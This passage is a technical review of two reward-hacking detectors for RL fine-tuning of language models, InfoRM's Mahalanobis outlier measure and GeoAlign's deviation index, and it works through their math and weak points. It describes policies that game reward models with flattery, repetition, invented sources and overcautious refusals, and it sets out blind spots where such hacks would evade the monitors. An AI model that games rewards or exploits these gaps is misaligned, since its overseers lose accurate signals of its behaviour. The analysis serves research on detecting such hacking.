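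InfoRM puts a short latent vector $s$ between the hidden state and the reward. The encoder, a single linear layer on the reward model, outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$ for each of $K$ latent coordinates. Miao and colleagues set $K$ to 128 or 256. The latent vector is a random draw from this distribution:

$$s = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

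where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A small network, the decoder $g$, predicts the reward from $s$ alone, so whatever the encoder leaves out cannot affect the reward.

The training goal comes from the information bottleneck, a general method for learning compact representations. Write $X$ for the text, $S$ for the latent vector and $Y$ for the human preference. The objective is

$$\max \; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

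Here the mutual information $I(S;Y)$ measures how much knowing the latent vector reduces uncertainty about the preference. $I(X;S \mid Y)$ is the information about the text, such as its topic or wording, that the vector still contains once the preference is known. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this extra information.

Neither quantity is practical to compute for text, so training maximises a lower bound instead. For one pair, the bound is

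$$\log \sigma\big(g(s^w) - g(s^l)\big) \;-\; \beta \sum_{x \in \{x^w, x^l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \sigma^2(x)) \,\big\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary preference objective. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, to penalise any departure from the same standard Gaussian for every input. If the coordinates are independent, with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the divergence equals $\tfrac12 \sum_j (\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2)$. A coordinate adds nothing to this sum if it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every text, but it then carries no information about the text.

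Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 per response, or 0.16 per pair when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the coordinate raises the reward gap from 0 to 2, the first term improves from −0.69 to −0.13 (ignoring the noise), which is much more than the penalty. Another coordinate might have a mean of 1 for cooking and −1 for law. Its penalty is the same, but it doesn't raise the reward gap because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so training turns it into pure noise.

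Length is harder to filter out, because the bottleneck can retain it if length predicts the annotators' choices well enough to offset the penalty for encoding it. Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as a filter for features irrelevant to human preference, but its objective does not distinguish causes of preference from correlates. The bottleneck can still help when two features predict mostly the same choices, since keeping both incurs a larger penalty than keeping only the better predictor.

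The results suggest that it helps. On Llama2-7B, Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than policies trained with a standard reward model. They also used four base models to compare how accurately the two kinds of reward model predicted preferences. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. On data like the training data, the difference ranged from 0.4 points in favour of the standard model to 2.4 points in favour of InfoRM. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the bottleneck removes features that predict preferences only in the training data. Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem that bounds the generalisation error by the information in the latent vector, but it covers new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and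 reinforcement learning moves the policy's responses away from that distribution.

In a simulation in the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues replaced human annotators with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. When they trained a policy against a standard small reward model, hacking was directly visible because the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout, even after they deliberately flipped 25% of the labels.

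In the experiments with real human preferences, GPT-4 compared the responses. Policies trained with InfoRM won more comparisons than they lost against policies trained with a standard reward model, on all four base models and all four test sets. The advantage was less consistent when the standard model's policy also had a KL penalty, which keeps its token probabilities close to the SFT model's. Against that policy, InfoRM without a KL penalty lost more comparisons than it won on both harmlessness test sets for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The largest of these losses was on Qwen2.5-7B, where InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%.

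### From distances to a share of outliers

The detector needs responses from the SFT model and from the policy in training. Miao and colleagues describe four steps.

1. Pass both sets of responses through InfoRM's encoder to get their latent vectors.
2. Estimate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the SFT vectors, and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_i^2$ of each policy response $i$ from them.
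3. Convert each distance to a chi-squared p-value, $p_i = 1 - F(d_i^2)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function.
4. Flag every response with $p_i$ below a significance level $\alpha$, such as 0.01, and report the flagged share of the $N$ policy responses:

$$\mathrm{MOP} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(p_i < \alpha)$$

In a small example, the latent space has two uncorrelated coordinates, and the SFT responses have mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The p-value in two dimensions is $e^{-d^2/2}$, so the test flags any response with a squared distance $d^2$ above 9.21.

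| Policy response | Latent vector | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | p-value | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.25) | 1.03 | 0.5 | 0.78 | No |
| B | (4, 0.5) | 4.03 | 5.0 | 0.082 | No |
| C | (1, 1.75) | 2.02 | 12.5 | 0.002 | Yes |
| D | (5, −1) | 5.10 | 10.25 | 0.006 | Yes |
| E | (−2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 2.0 | 0.37 | No |

Two of the five responses are outliers, so MOP is 40%. Response C is the second closest to the mean in Euclidean distance but has the highest Mahalanobis distance, because it differs from the mean along the coordinate in which SFT responses hardly vary.

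If the policy had not changed and the Gaussian assumption held exactly, MOP would average 1%. With 128 dimensions, the squared distance of a normal response averages 128, and the threshold is about 168.

### The Cluster Separation Index

The 2024 paper used a different measure. The Cluster Separation Index groups the policy's latent vectors into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$ using DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds densely packed groups without being told how many there are. It then takes the Euclidean distance $d_i$ from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response, and adds these up with each cluster weighted by its size:

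$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i| \cdot d_i$$

On the Anthropic-Helpful prompts, Miao and colleagues saw the index jump between steps 600 and 700 of training with a standard reward model and stay high afterwards. Outliers appeared in plots of the latent space at the same time. The researchers observed similar jumps on sixteen datasets.

They don't say why they replaced the index, but the formula has weaknesses. Suppose 90 of 100 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest SFT response, and ten hacked responses form another at a distance of 8. The index is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. With 200 responses in the same proportions, it would be 250, although the policy is no worse. If one odd SFT response lay at a distance of 1 from the hacked cluster, the index for the original 100 would fall to 55. If the test flagged exactly the hacked responses, MOP would be 10% for both 100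 and 200 responses, and one odd SFT response would change it little.

DBSCAN also leaves isolated points outside every cluster, so the formula omits scattered hacks unless the software treats each one as its own cluster. The index relies on Euclidean distance, which did badly in the 2025 comparison of distance measures.

In 2024 Miao and colleagues acknowledged that their monitoring lags behind training and requires generating responses on test datasets. MOP partly addresses these limitations. Once the SFT mean and covariance are available, the detector can score each response individually, and the matrix product in 128 dimensions takes roughly 16,000 multiplications. The detector needs an extra pass through InfoRM for every response unless InfoRM also supplies the reward, in which case its encoder has already processed every rollout.

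### Evidence that hacked responses are outliers

Miao and colleagues trained policies from the base models Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They generated responses to prompts from fifteen datasets covering dialogue, safety, factual questions and other tasks, and used GPT-4 to identify which of the policies' responses were hacked. They report that, for every model and dataset, hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's other responses, which stayed close to the SFT group.

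When a policy was trained against a standard reward model, MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply as outliers appeared in plots of the latent space. This agreement suggests that MOP was computed correctly, but it is weak evidence of hacking because the plots and MOP use the same latent vectors. Win rates judged by GPT-4 are better evidence because they don't use the latent space. By that measure, policies trained with a standard reward model got markedly worse late in training.

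The appendix extends the MOP curves to all fifteen datasets for Llama2-7B, but the curves for the other three models cover only three datasets. The evidence is plotted distributions and curves, with no AUROC, recall or false positive rate, so a reader can't tell how many hacked responses the 0.01 threshold misses or how MOP compares with another detector.

There is also some evidence that MOP can help choose settings. MOP rose sharply late in training with $\beta$ below 0.1, but not at 0.1 or above, and GPT-4's win rates independently favoured 0.1. This evidence would be stronger if one fixed encoder had scored all the policies. Each value of $\beta$ produces a different InfoRM, so if each policy's MOP came from its own reward model, differences in MOP could reflect changes in the reward model as well as in the policy.

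Miao and colleagues also present low MOP as evidence that their training methods reduce hacking. This is close to circular for the version that subtracts the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, because it trains the policy to reduce the same distance that MOP measures. Early stopping based on MOP is a fairer test, since they judged the resulting policies by win rate.

### Why the choice of distance mattered

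Miao and colleagues compared three distances in the same latent space, using Llama2-7B and prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Hacked responses formed a distinct group under Mahalanobis distance but overlapped heavily with the other responses under Euclidean distance. Cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses.

The Euclidean result makes sense if hacked responses differ from SFT responses along directions in which SFT responses vary little, as response C does in the example. Image classifiers and the quirky models showed the same pattern. In the quirky models, dropping low-variance components made Mahalanobis distance less accurate.

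The cosine result probably reflects the setup of the comparison. If cosine distance is measured between a response's vector and the SFT mean, it depends on where the origin lies. Suppose the mean has a length of 10 and a response lies 1 away from it in a perpendicular direction. The cosine distance is then 1 − 10/√101 ≈ 0.005, even if a deviation of 1 is much larger than is typical in the SFT set. Values near zero for every response suggest that the mean is long compared with the spread around it, which is somewhat surprising because the training penalty pulls latent means towards zero. Subtracting the mean before measuring angles would have been a fairer test of cosine distance. The experiment is good evidence for using the covariance, but it covers one model and one dataset, and it doesn't show that direction is uninformative.

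### The pattern depends on the projection

Miao and colleagues found that the latent space of a standard reward model was more dispersed than InfoRM's, and that its outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that MOP applies only in InfoRM's latent space. In 2024 they had already called other reward models incompatible with this kind of detection. A team with an ordinary reward model would therefore have to train an InfoRM as well to monitor its policy this way.

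The paper attributes the difference to the bottleneck. That is plausible, but InfoRM's latent space differs from a standard hidden state in several ways. It has 128 or 256 coordinates instead of thousands, which alone makes the covariance much easier to estimate. Training also adds noise to it and penalises the information it holds. The paper doesn't test an encoder of the same width with $\beta$ set to zero, which would show whether the information penalty matters. It also doesn't reduce the standard model's hidden states to 128 principal components, which would show whether the number of dimensions explains most of the effect.

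If a small dimension alone is enough, detection would take much less work, because PCA needs no new reward model. If the penalty is essential, the detector's success depends on what the encoder learned to keep when it was trained on the preference data, and a new domain would probably need new preference data.

### The p-values are probably not calibrated

Two footnotes in the 2025 paper give reasons to doubt that the test flags only 1% of normal responses.

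Miao and colleagues apply a "locality-preserving mapping" to the latent vectors before testing, which makes hacked responses easier to identify as outliers. They don't specify the mapping, the number of dimensions it produces or the data used to fit it. A linear map fitted once on SFT responses would be harmless, because a linear map of a Gaussian is still Gaussian. A method like t-SNE or UMAP would be a serious problem, since both distort the distances that the test relies on. If the mapping also uses policy responses, the space changes during training, and MOP at step 200 is not strictly comparable with MOP at step 800.

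The mapping also fits poorly with one of the paper's reasons for using Mahalanobis distance. Miao and colleagues say they chose it partly because it works directly in the original latent space, whereas t-SNE has to reduce all the vectors first and so is too slow for monitoring during training. The distance they use as a training penalty does work directly in that space, but MOP, according to a footnote, uses vectors that have gone through a further step.

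According to the other footnote, the method discards SFT vectors that fall outside a high-probability ellipsoid around the mean, so that the rest are approximately Gaussian. Suppose 5% of ordinary SFT responses lie beyond the distance where the p-value reaches 0.01, because the true distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Removing them makes the remaining set look more Gaussian, but an unchanged policy would still produce such responses 5% of the time. The test would flag them, so MOP would start at 5% or more instead of 1%.

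The error from estimating the covariance would also be large if the vectors still had 128 dimensions when the test was run. If the covariance were estimated from 1,000 Gaussian SFT responses, about 14% of new responses from the same SFT model would exceed the threshold. The squared distances of the 1,000 responses would average 128, while those of new responses from the same model would average about 147. A plot comparing those 1,000 responses with new policy responses would therefore show a gap even if the policy were still identical to the SFT model. Mapping the vectors to a few dimensions before estimating the covariance would remove most of this error.

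MOP stays low early in training, when the policy is still close to the SFT model, which is some evidence that false positives are not overwhelming. An easy direct check would be to generate a second set of SFT responses to new prompts and compare their MOP with 1%. If it were 6%, MOP could still track the trend of a training run, but a MOP of 10% wouldn't mean that a tenth of the responses are hacked.

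### What GPT-4 counted as hacking

The labels come from GPT-4, which is given a query and a response and asked whether the response repeats itself severely, refuses a harmless request out of excessive caution, or drifts far from the question. One published example starts as a sound answer about soil for cacti, wishes the reader luck, and then explains how to move a succulent outdoors.

These faults are common in policies trained too long against a reward model. They make a response look very different from an SFT response, so they are an easy test for any distance score. A response that flatters the user or supports a claim with an invented source fits none of the three descriptions, and GPT-4 would probably label it normal. If its latent vector also lay near the SFT responses, the plots would show it as a success for the detector, even though the detector had missed it.

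Miao and colleagues respond to doubts about AI labelling by citing their own earlier work, which they say shows that GPT-4's labels stay close to human standards. This supports the claim that GPT-4 applies the three criteria much as a person would, but it doesn't address hacks that the criteria leave out, for which an unsupervised detector is most needed. GPT-4 also supplies the win rates, so a flaw that it rates favourably could escape both checks. The large reward model from the 2024 simulation would have been a useful alternative, since the gap between its score and the small model's score measures hacking without relying on a list of known faults.

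### When a response is far away because it is better

Miao and colleagues used their methods to train policies that beat the SFT model in GPT-4's comparisons, yet the responses that GPT-4 labelled normal stayed near the SFT group. In their experiments, policies got better without becoming outliers, which is an empirical reply to the objection that some of the distance from the SFT model is improvement.

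How far this extends depends on how much the policy improves, because InfoRM computes the reward from the same vector that the detector measures. A policy that learned to give much better answers, and earned much higher rewards for them, could therefore raise MOP without reward hacking. If the decoder were linear, a response whose reward was $m$ standard deviations above the SFT average would have a Mahalanobis distance of at least $m$. In 128 dimensions, if the other directions contribute their usual 127 to the squared distance, the reward has to rise by about 6.4 standard deviations before the total passes 168. In a two-dimensional space that included the reward direction, a rise of about 2.9 standard deviations would typically be enough to flag the response. The real decoder is not linear, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show why the undisclosed dimension of the mapping matters.

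The experiments also trained each policy fairly lightly, with a single pass through the training prompts and responses of at most 512 tokens. A long run that teaches a model to reason for thousands of tokens would change its responses far more, so an SFT reference would probably become outdated.

The opposite error is to miss a hack that stays close to the SFT responses. Wang and colleagues argue that every practical evaluator compresses many qualities into a score, so some behaviours with important differences get the same score. InfoRM compresses responses deliberately, and if its encoder gives a fabricated argument the same latent vector as a valid proof, the two get the same reward and the same anomaly score. A larger $\beta$ makes this more likely, and Miao and colleagues warn that too much compression can lose useful information.

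The meaning of a low MOP depends on which reward model the policy was trained against. The sharp rises in MOP occurred in policies trained against a standard reward model, with InfoRM used only for monitoring, so training did not reward them for fooling InfoRM's encoder. Training on InfoRM's own reward does reward this, which makes a low MOP harder to interpret. On the harmlessness prompts, InfoRM-trained policies lost some of their win rate late in training and their responses deviated slightly in the latent space, so the distance detected at least part of the problem. It is probably safer to monitor with an InfoRM that isn't used for the reward, preferably one trained on different preference data, so that the two models are less likely to share flaws.

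## Detecting rollouts whose direction disagrees with the batch

InfoRM's detector needs a specially trained reward model and a set of responses from before reinforcement learning. GeoAlign needs neither, so it also works when a program does the grading.

In Zhou and colleagues' account, each rollout in a policy update pushes the policy's weights in some direction, and its advantage sets the strength of the push. Most methods for coping with unreliable rewards change only the strength. If two rollouts have similar advantages but push in opposite directions, the total update depends heavily on which rollouts happened to be in the batch. Zhou and colleagues call this directional inconsistency and consider it a key source of training instability. Measuring it directly would require a separate gradient for every rollout, which takes a lot of computation, so GeoAlign uses differences between hidden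 states as a stand-in. Zhou and colleagues leave a formal link between these differences and gradients to future work.

### From rewards to displacements

For each prompt $i$, the policy generates $K$ rollouts with rewards $r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,K}$. GeoAlign reads the last layer's hidden state $h_{i,k}$ at the final token of each rollout and forms every pair whose rewards differ:

$$\mathcal{P}_i = \{(k,\ell) : r_{i,k} > r_{i,\ell}\}$$

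For each pair, it takes the displacement from the lower-reward rollout to the higher-reward one and scales it to length 1:

$$u_{i,k,\ell} = \frac{h_{i,k} - h_{i,\ell}}{\lVert h_{i,k} - h_{i,\ell} \rVert}$$

The scaling may help to detect lucky guesses. If a guess reaches the right answer but its hidden state is almost the same as those of the failed attempts, the displacement from a failed attempt to the guess is short and its direction is mostly noise. The displacement to a sound solution should instead point in whatever direction correct solutions share.

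If all the rewards for a prompt are equal, there are no pairs and GeoAlign leaves the rollouts alone.

### Training the projector

Raw displacements point in many directions, because two responses also differ in wording and style. In the paper's plots, their cosine similarities to the average displacement spread widely around zero. GeoAlign's projector $M$, a three-layer network, maps each displacement to $d'$ coordinates (the paper doesn't state the value of $d'$), in which the part related to reward should dominate.

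The projector learns to tell a displacement from its reverse. Since $u$ points towards higher reward, $-u$ points towards lower reward. A temporary linear classifier with weights $w$ tries to tell them apart, and training adjusts the classifier and the projector together to minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-w^\top M(u)}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{\,w^\top M(-u)}\right)$$

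The first term is small when $w^\top M(u)$ is large and positive. It equals 0.13 when $w^\top M(u) = 2$ and 2.13 when $w^\top M(u) = -2$. The second term does the same for the reversed displacement.

At each reinforcement learning step, the projector trains for up to 50 steps on the current batch's pairs. Training stops early once accuracy on held-out pairs passes 95% in mathematics or 85% in dialogue. GeoAlign then discards $w$. This process requires no extra backward pass through the policy.

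Zhou and colleagues estimate that GeoAlign adds 300 to 500 megabytes of GPU memory and about 1% to training time. The time estimate is right for the smaller model in mathematics, where the projector takes 4.2 seconds and a step takes about seven minutes. In dialogue, the projector takes 7.6 seconds and a step takes at most about 130 seconds, so the overhead is probably closer to 6%.

### The consensus direction and the Geometric Deviation Index

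Write $v_{i,k,\ell}$ for a projected displacement scaled to length 1. The consensus direction, which Zhou and colleagues call the prototype, is the average of these vectors over the whole batch, weighted by the difference in reward and scaled to length 1:

$$c = \operatorname{norm}\left(\sum_{(i,k,\ell)} (r_{i,k} - r_{i,\ell})\, v_{i,k,\ell}\right)$$

The deviation of a pair is its cosine distance from the consensus, and a rollout's Geometric Deviation Index (GDI) is the sum over all pairs that include it, whether as the higher-reward or the lower-reward member:

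$$s_{i,k,\ell} = 1 - v_{i,k,\ell}^\top c, \qquad \mathrm{GDI}(i,k) = \sum_{\text{pairs with } k} s$$

Each deviation lies between 0 and 2. The reward difference affects a pair's weight in the consensus but not in GDI. A pair with rewards of 0.501 and 0.500 can therefore add as much to a rollout's score as a pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, even though the order of the first two may be due to chance.

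### One prompt with four rollouts

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the projector leaves displacements unchanged. The first coordinate tracks response quality. Rollout B is as poor as rollout D, but it has a flattering tone, which the reward model overrates. This tone shows up in the second coordinate.

| Rollout | Hidden state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (16, 0) | 0.9 |
| B | (0, 12) | 0.7 |
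| C | (9, 0) | 0.4 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0.1 |

The four rewards give six pairs. For A and B, the displacement is (16, 0) − (0, 12) = (16, −12), which has length 20, so the unit displacement is (0.8, −0.6).

| Pair (higher, lower) | Reward difference | Unit displacement | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.52 |
| A, C | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.09 |
| A, D | 0.8 | (1, 0) | 0.09 |
| B, C | 0.3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.21 |
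| B, D | 0.6 | (0, 1) | 0.59 |
| C, D | 0.3 | (1, 0) | 0.09 |

If this prompt were the whole batch, the weighted sum of the displacements would be (1.58, 0.72). Dividing it by its length, 1.74, gives the consensus direction (0.91, 0.41), which is used to calculate the last column. Adding up each rollout's three pairs gives a GDI of 0.70 for A, 2.32 for B, 1.39 for C and 0.77 for D.

B has the highest score, as it should. C comes second, although its reward is fair, because the pair that ranks B above C counts against both. B has also shifted the consensus about 25 degrees towards itself. In a batch of 96 prompts, the other pairs would outweigh it, and if they kept the consensus at (1, 0), the scores would be 0.2, 2.8, 1.6 and 1.0.

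The score depends on the reward as well as the response. If the reward model had given B a reward of 0, the lowest of the four, and the consensus had stayed the same, B's GDI would be 1.6 instead of 2.8.

### The density threshold

GeoAlign takes its threshold from the batch's own scores. It estimates their distribution by placing a small bell curve of width $b$ on each of the $n$ scores and averaging the curves:

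$$\hat f(s) = \frac{1}{nb}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mathrm{GDI}_j}{b}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. It flags a rollout if its score lies in the upper tail and the density there is less than $\alpha$ times the peak density. Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 for mathematics and 0.12 for dialogue. They then replace each flagged rollout with another one for the same prompt.

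The number of rollouts this flags depends on the shape of the tail. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the cut-off in mathematics would be 2.45 standard deviations above the peak and would flag about 11 of 1,536 rollouts. In dialogue it would be 2.06 standard deviations above the peak and would flag about 15 of 768. If the density instead fell exponentially from its peak, the cut-offs would flag about 77 rollouts in mathematics and 92 in dialogue. Zhou and colleagues describe the tail as long but don't report how many rollouts they flagged.

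### Results on mathematics and dialogue

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 17,398 competition problems, with a program checking the answers. They also trained both sizes on dialogue, using continuous scores from the reward model ArmoRM. For mathematics, they reported the average accuracy on six benchmarks over the last five evaluations of a run. For dialogue, Qwen-MAX, another Alibaba model, compared responses in both orders and scored them from 0 to 1.

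| Method | Mathematics, 1.7B | Mathematics, 4B | Dialogue, 1.7B | Dialogue, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.20 | 42.14 | 0.4305 | 0.4473 |
| Plain GRPO | 39.81 | 54.78 | 0.8354 | 0.8672 |
| Best other method | 40.13 | 55.57 | 0.8556 | 0.8771 |
| GeoAlign | 40.44 | 55.94 | 0.8885 | 0.8894 |

Of the other methods, Seed-GRPO did best in mathematics and a version of PF-PPO did best in dialogue. Seed-GRPO makes smaller updates on prompts where the policy's answers vary in meaning. The PF-PPO version trains on the highest-reward rollout and a random selection of the rest.

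The improvement is clearest in dialogue. On the smaller model, the judge preferred GeoAlign's policy to plain GRPO's in 68.4% of comparisons and plain GRPO's in 10.8%. On the larger model, the split was 45.8% to 27.3%. ArmoRM's score rose only from 0.0839 to 0.0848 on the smaller model. These results are consistent with GeoAlign blocking updates that raise the reward without improving the responses. They could also mean that the judge favors something ArmoRM doesn't reward, such as longer answers.

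GeoAlign's gains in mathematics are much smaller, and on both models over half of the gain comes from AIME25, a competition exam with 30 questions. Its lead there was 2.17 points on the smaller model and 3.66 on the larger. Its lead on the other five benchmarks averaged 0.32 and 0.65 points, respectively.

Scores on benchmarks this small are noisy. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models repeatedly and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds. Zhou and colleagues reduced this noise by sampling eight answers to each AIME question at each of the five evaluations. Even so, if they sampled one answer per question on the three largest benchmarks, the difference between two averages could have a standard error from sampling of up to 0.7 points, about as large as the 0.63-point gain on the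 smaller model. The 1.16-point gain on the larger model is harder to attribute to sampling, but it may still reflect variation between training runs, since Zhou and colleagues don't report repeated full runs.

In three runs of the first 100 steps on the smaller model, each with a different random seed, GeoAlign's accuracy in mathematics averaged 37.93 (standard deviation 0.22), compared with 36.95 (0.15) for plain GRPO. In dialogue, GeoAlign's ArmoRM score averaged 0.0778 (0.0006), compared with 0.0754 (0.0003) for GRPO. Both gaps are several times the spread between seeds, which makes this the best evidence that GeoAlign has a real effect.

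However, both gaps were smaller by the end of a full run, which takes about 180 steps in mathematics and 360 in dialogue. In dialogue the gap fell from 0.0024 to 0.0009, so part of the benefit may be faster learning rather than a better final policy. GeoAlign's scores also varied slightly more between seeds than plain GRPO's, so these runs are not evidence that it makes training more repeatable.

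### Deliberately corrupted rewards

To test whether GeoAlign copes with bad rewards, Zhou and colleagues corrupted some while training the smaller model. In mathematics, they flipped 5% of the rewards from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In dialogue, they corrupted 5% or 10%. Responses that had scored below their group's mean received the group's highest reward, and those that had scored above it received the lowest.

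| Method | Mathematics, clean | 5% corrupted | Dialogue (ArmoRM), clean | 5% corrupted | 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 39.81 | 36.98 | 0.0839 | 0.0826 | 0.0808 |
| Seed-GRPO | 40.13 | 37.87 | 0.0844 | 0.0820 | 0.0805 |
| GeoAlign | 40.44 | 38.20 | 0.0848 | 0.0833 | 0.0820 |

GeoAlign has the highest score in every column, but it prevented only a small part of the damage from corrupted rewards. In mathematics, it lost 2.24 points compared with 2.83 for plain GRPO, so it avoided about a fifth of the loss. Seed-GRPO, which doesn't use displacements, lost 2.26. In dialogue, GeoAlign lost slightly more than plain GRPO at 5% corruption and slightly less at 10%. It already had most of its dialogue lead with clean rewards.

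Plots that rank rollouts by GDI give more direct evidence that the score picks up bad rewards, because corrupted rollouts cluster at the high end in both tasks. But random corruption is an easy case, because the errors share no direction and can't shift the consensus much. A real hack can shift the consensus because it makes the same mistake in many responses.

### Rare outcomes join more pairs

The clustering of corrupted rollouts in mathematics could also result from the formula for GDI. With binary rewards, every pair contains one correct rollout and one wrong one. If 2 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct rollout is in 14 pairs and each wrong one is in 2. If all the deviations are equal, each correct rollout has seven times the GDI of a wrong one.

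The ratio between the group averages doesn't even depend on the deviations being equal. Every pair adds the same deviation to one correct and one wrong rollout, so the two groups have the same total GDI. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, then

$$\frac{\text{average GDI of correct rollouts}}{\text{average GDI of wrong rollouts}} = \frac{G-k}{k}$$

whatever the hidden states are.

| Correct out of 16 | Pairs per correct rollout | Pairs per wrong rollout | Ratio of average GDI |
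|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 14 | 1/7 |

GeoAlign applies one threshold to the whole batch, so it will tend to flag rare correct answers to hard problems and rare wrong answers to easy ones. A lone correct answer with a deviation of 0.2 in each of its 15 pairs has a GDI of 3. A misgraded rollout on a half-solved problem is in only 8 pairs, so it needs an average deviation of 0.375 to reach the same GDI.

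Pair counts alone can also produce a long tail, even when every pair has the same deviation. For example, if 15 prompts have 16 rollouts each, with 1 correct rollout for the first prompt, 2 for the second and so on up to 15, then 30 of the 240 rollouts belong to one pair and only 2 belong to fifteen. In mathematics, some of the long tail of GDI would therefore appear without any directional conflict, although Zhou and colleagues interpret the tail as a sign that such conflict is concentrated in a few rollouts.

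Flipping a reward usually raises a rollout's pair count. Suppose a problem has 2 correct rollouts out of 16 and one random reward flips. With probability 14/16, the flip marks a wrong answer as correct. That rollout then belongs to 13 pairs, while each remaining wrong answer belongs to 3. GeoAlign could therefore give the corrupted mathematics rollouts high scores even if their directions carried no information about corruption.

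The dialogue result doesn't have this problem. When continuous rewards have no ties, every rollout is in seven pairs. A corrupted response gets exactly the same reward as the best or worst response in its group, so it is in only six. Its high GDI must therefore come from the deviations, which makes the dialogue plots much better evidence that direction matters.

Pair counts also track the size of GRPO's updates. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, notes that when a share $p$ of a group is correct, the advantage of a correct rollout scales as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A wrong rollout's advantage has size $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the correct-to-wrong ratio is $(1-p)/p$, the same as for average GDI. So within a prompt, a high GDI partly means that the rollout has a large effect on the policy.

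This partly justifies the sum, because a misleading rollout does more harm when its advantage is large. But GeoAlign might therefore stabilise training by removing large updates, whether or not they are misleading. Zhou and colleagues found that GeoAlign reduced the policy's KL divergence from its reference and the share of updates that GRPO clipped, and they attribute this to directional correction. Removing the rollouts with the largest advantages could have the same effect. A control that flags rollouts by pair count alone could separate the two explanations, but they don't report one.

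### Does GeoAlign suppress unusual correct solutions?

In response to the objection that GeoAlign might penalise creative solutions, Zhou and colleagues argue that a correct but unconventional solution helps to define the consensus because it is the higher-reward member of its pairs. They say GeoAlign flags a rollout only when its displacements contradict the consensus, typically because of hacking or faulty logic.

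A rare solution has little influence on the consensus, though. A problem with $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$ contributes $k(G-k)$ pairs, and Beliaev notes that this number is highest when half the rollouts are correct. With 16 rollouts, a half-solved problem contributes 64 pairs, while a problem solved once contributes 15. The consensus therefore comes mostly from problems of medium difficulty, and the one correct answer to a very hard problem appears in 15 pairs, each of which may deviate from it.

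Zhou and colleagues tested the objection with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A problem that the policy solves in 2 of 64 samples has a Pass@1 of 3% but a Pass@32 of 75%, so Pass@$k$ at high $k$ shows whether the policy can still find rare solutions. On AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23, GeoAlign's Pass@$k$ curve rose at least as steeply as plain GRPO's at every $k$, so GeoAlign's flagging did not visibly reduce the range of problems that the policy could solve.

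This is reassuring, but plain GRPO is a weak baseline for diversity. *ReCo* (2026) reports that GRPO can reduce coverage at high $k$ because it concentrates probability on responses that were already frequent. *F-GRPO* (2026) reports a loss at Pass@256, well beyond the 64 samples in GeoAlign's test, and recovers much of it by reweighting. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), reinforcing correct solutions that the model rarely writes improved the chance of finding a correct answer among many samples. Such solutions aren't always the only correct ones in their groups, but on hard problems they probably often are. Flagging them may therefore give up an improvement over GRPO, even if it doesn't make the policy worse than GRPO.

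### How much of the alignment is built in

After projection, nearly 90% of displacements have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the consensus direction. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the projector reveals a coherent structure hidden in the raw states. But the training objective produces some of this alignment by design. For a projected displacement $M(u)$, the gradient of its term in the loss is

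$$-\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w^\top M(u)}}\; w$$

This gradient lies along $w$ for every pair, so training pushes all the projected displacements in the same direction.

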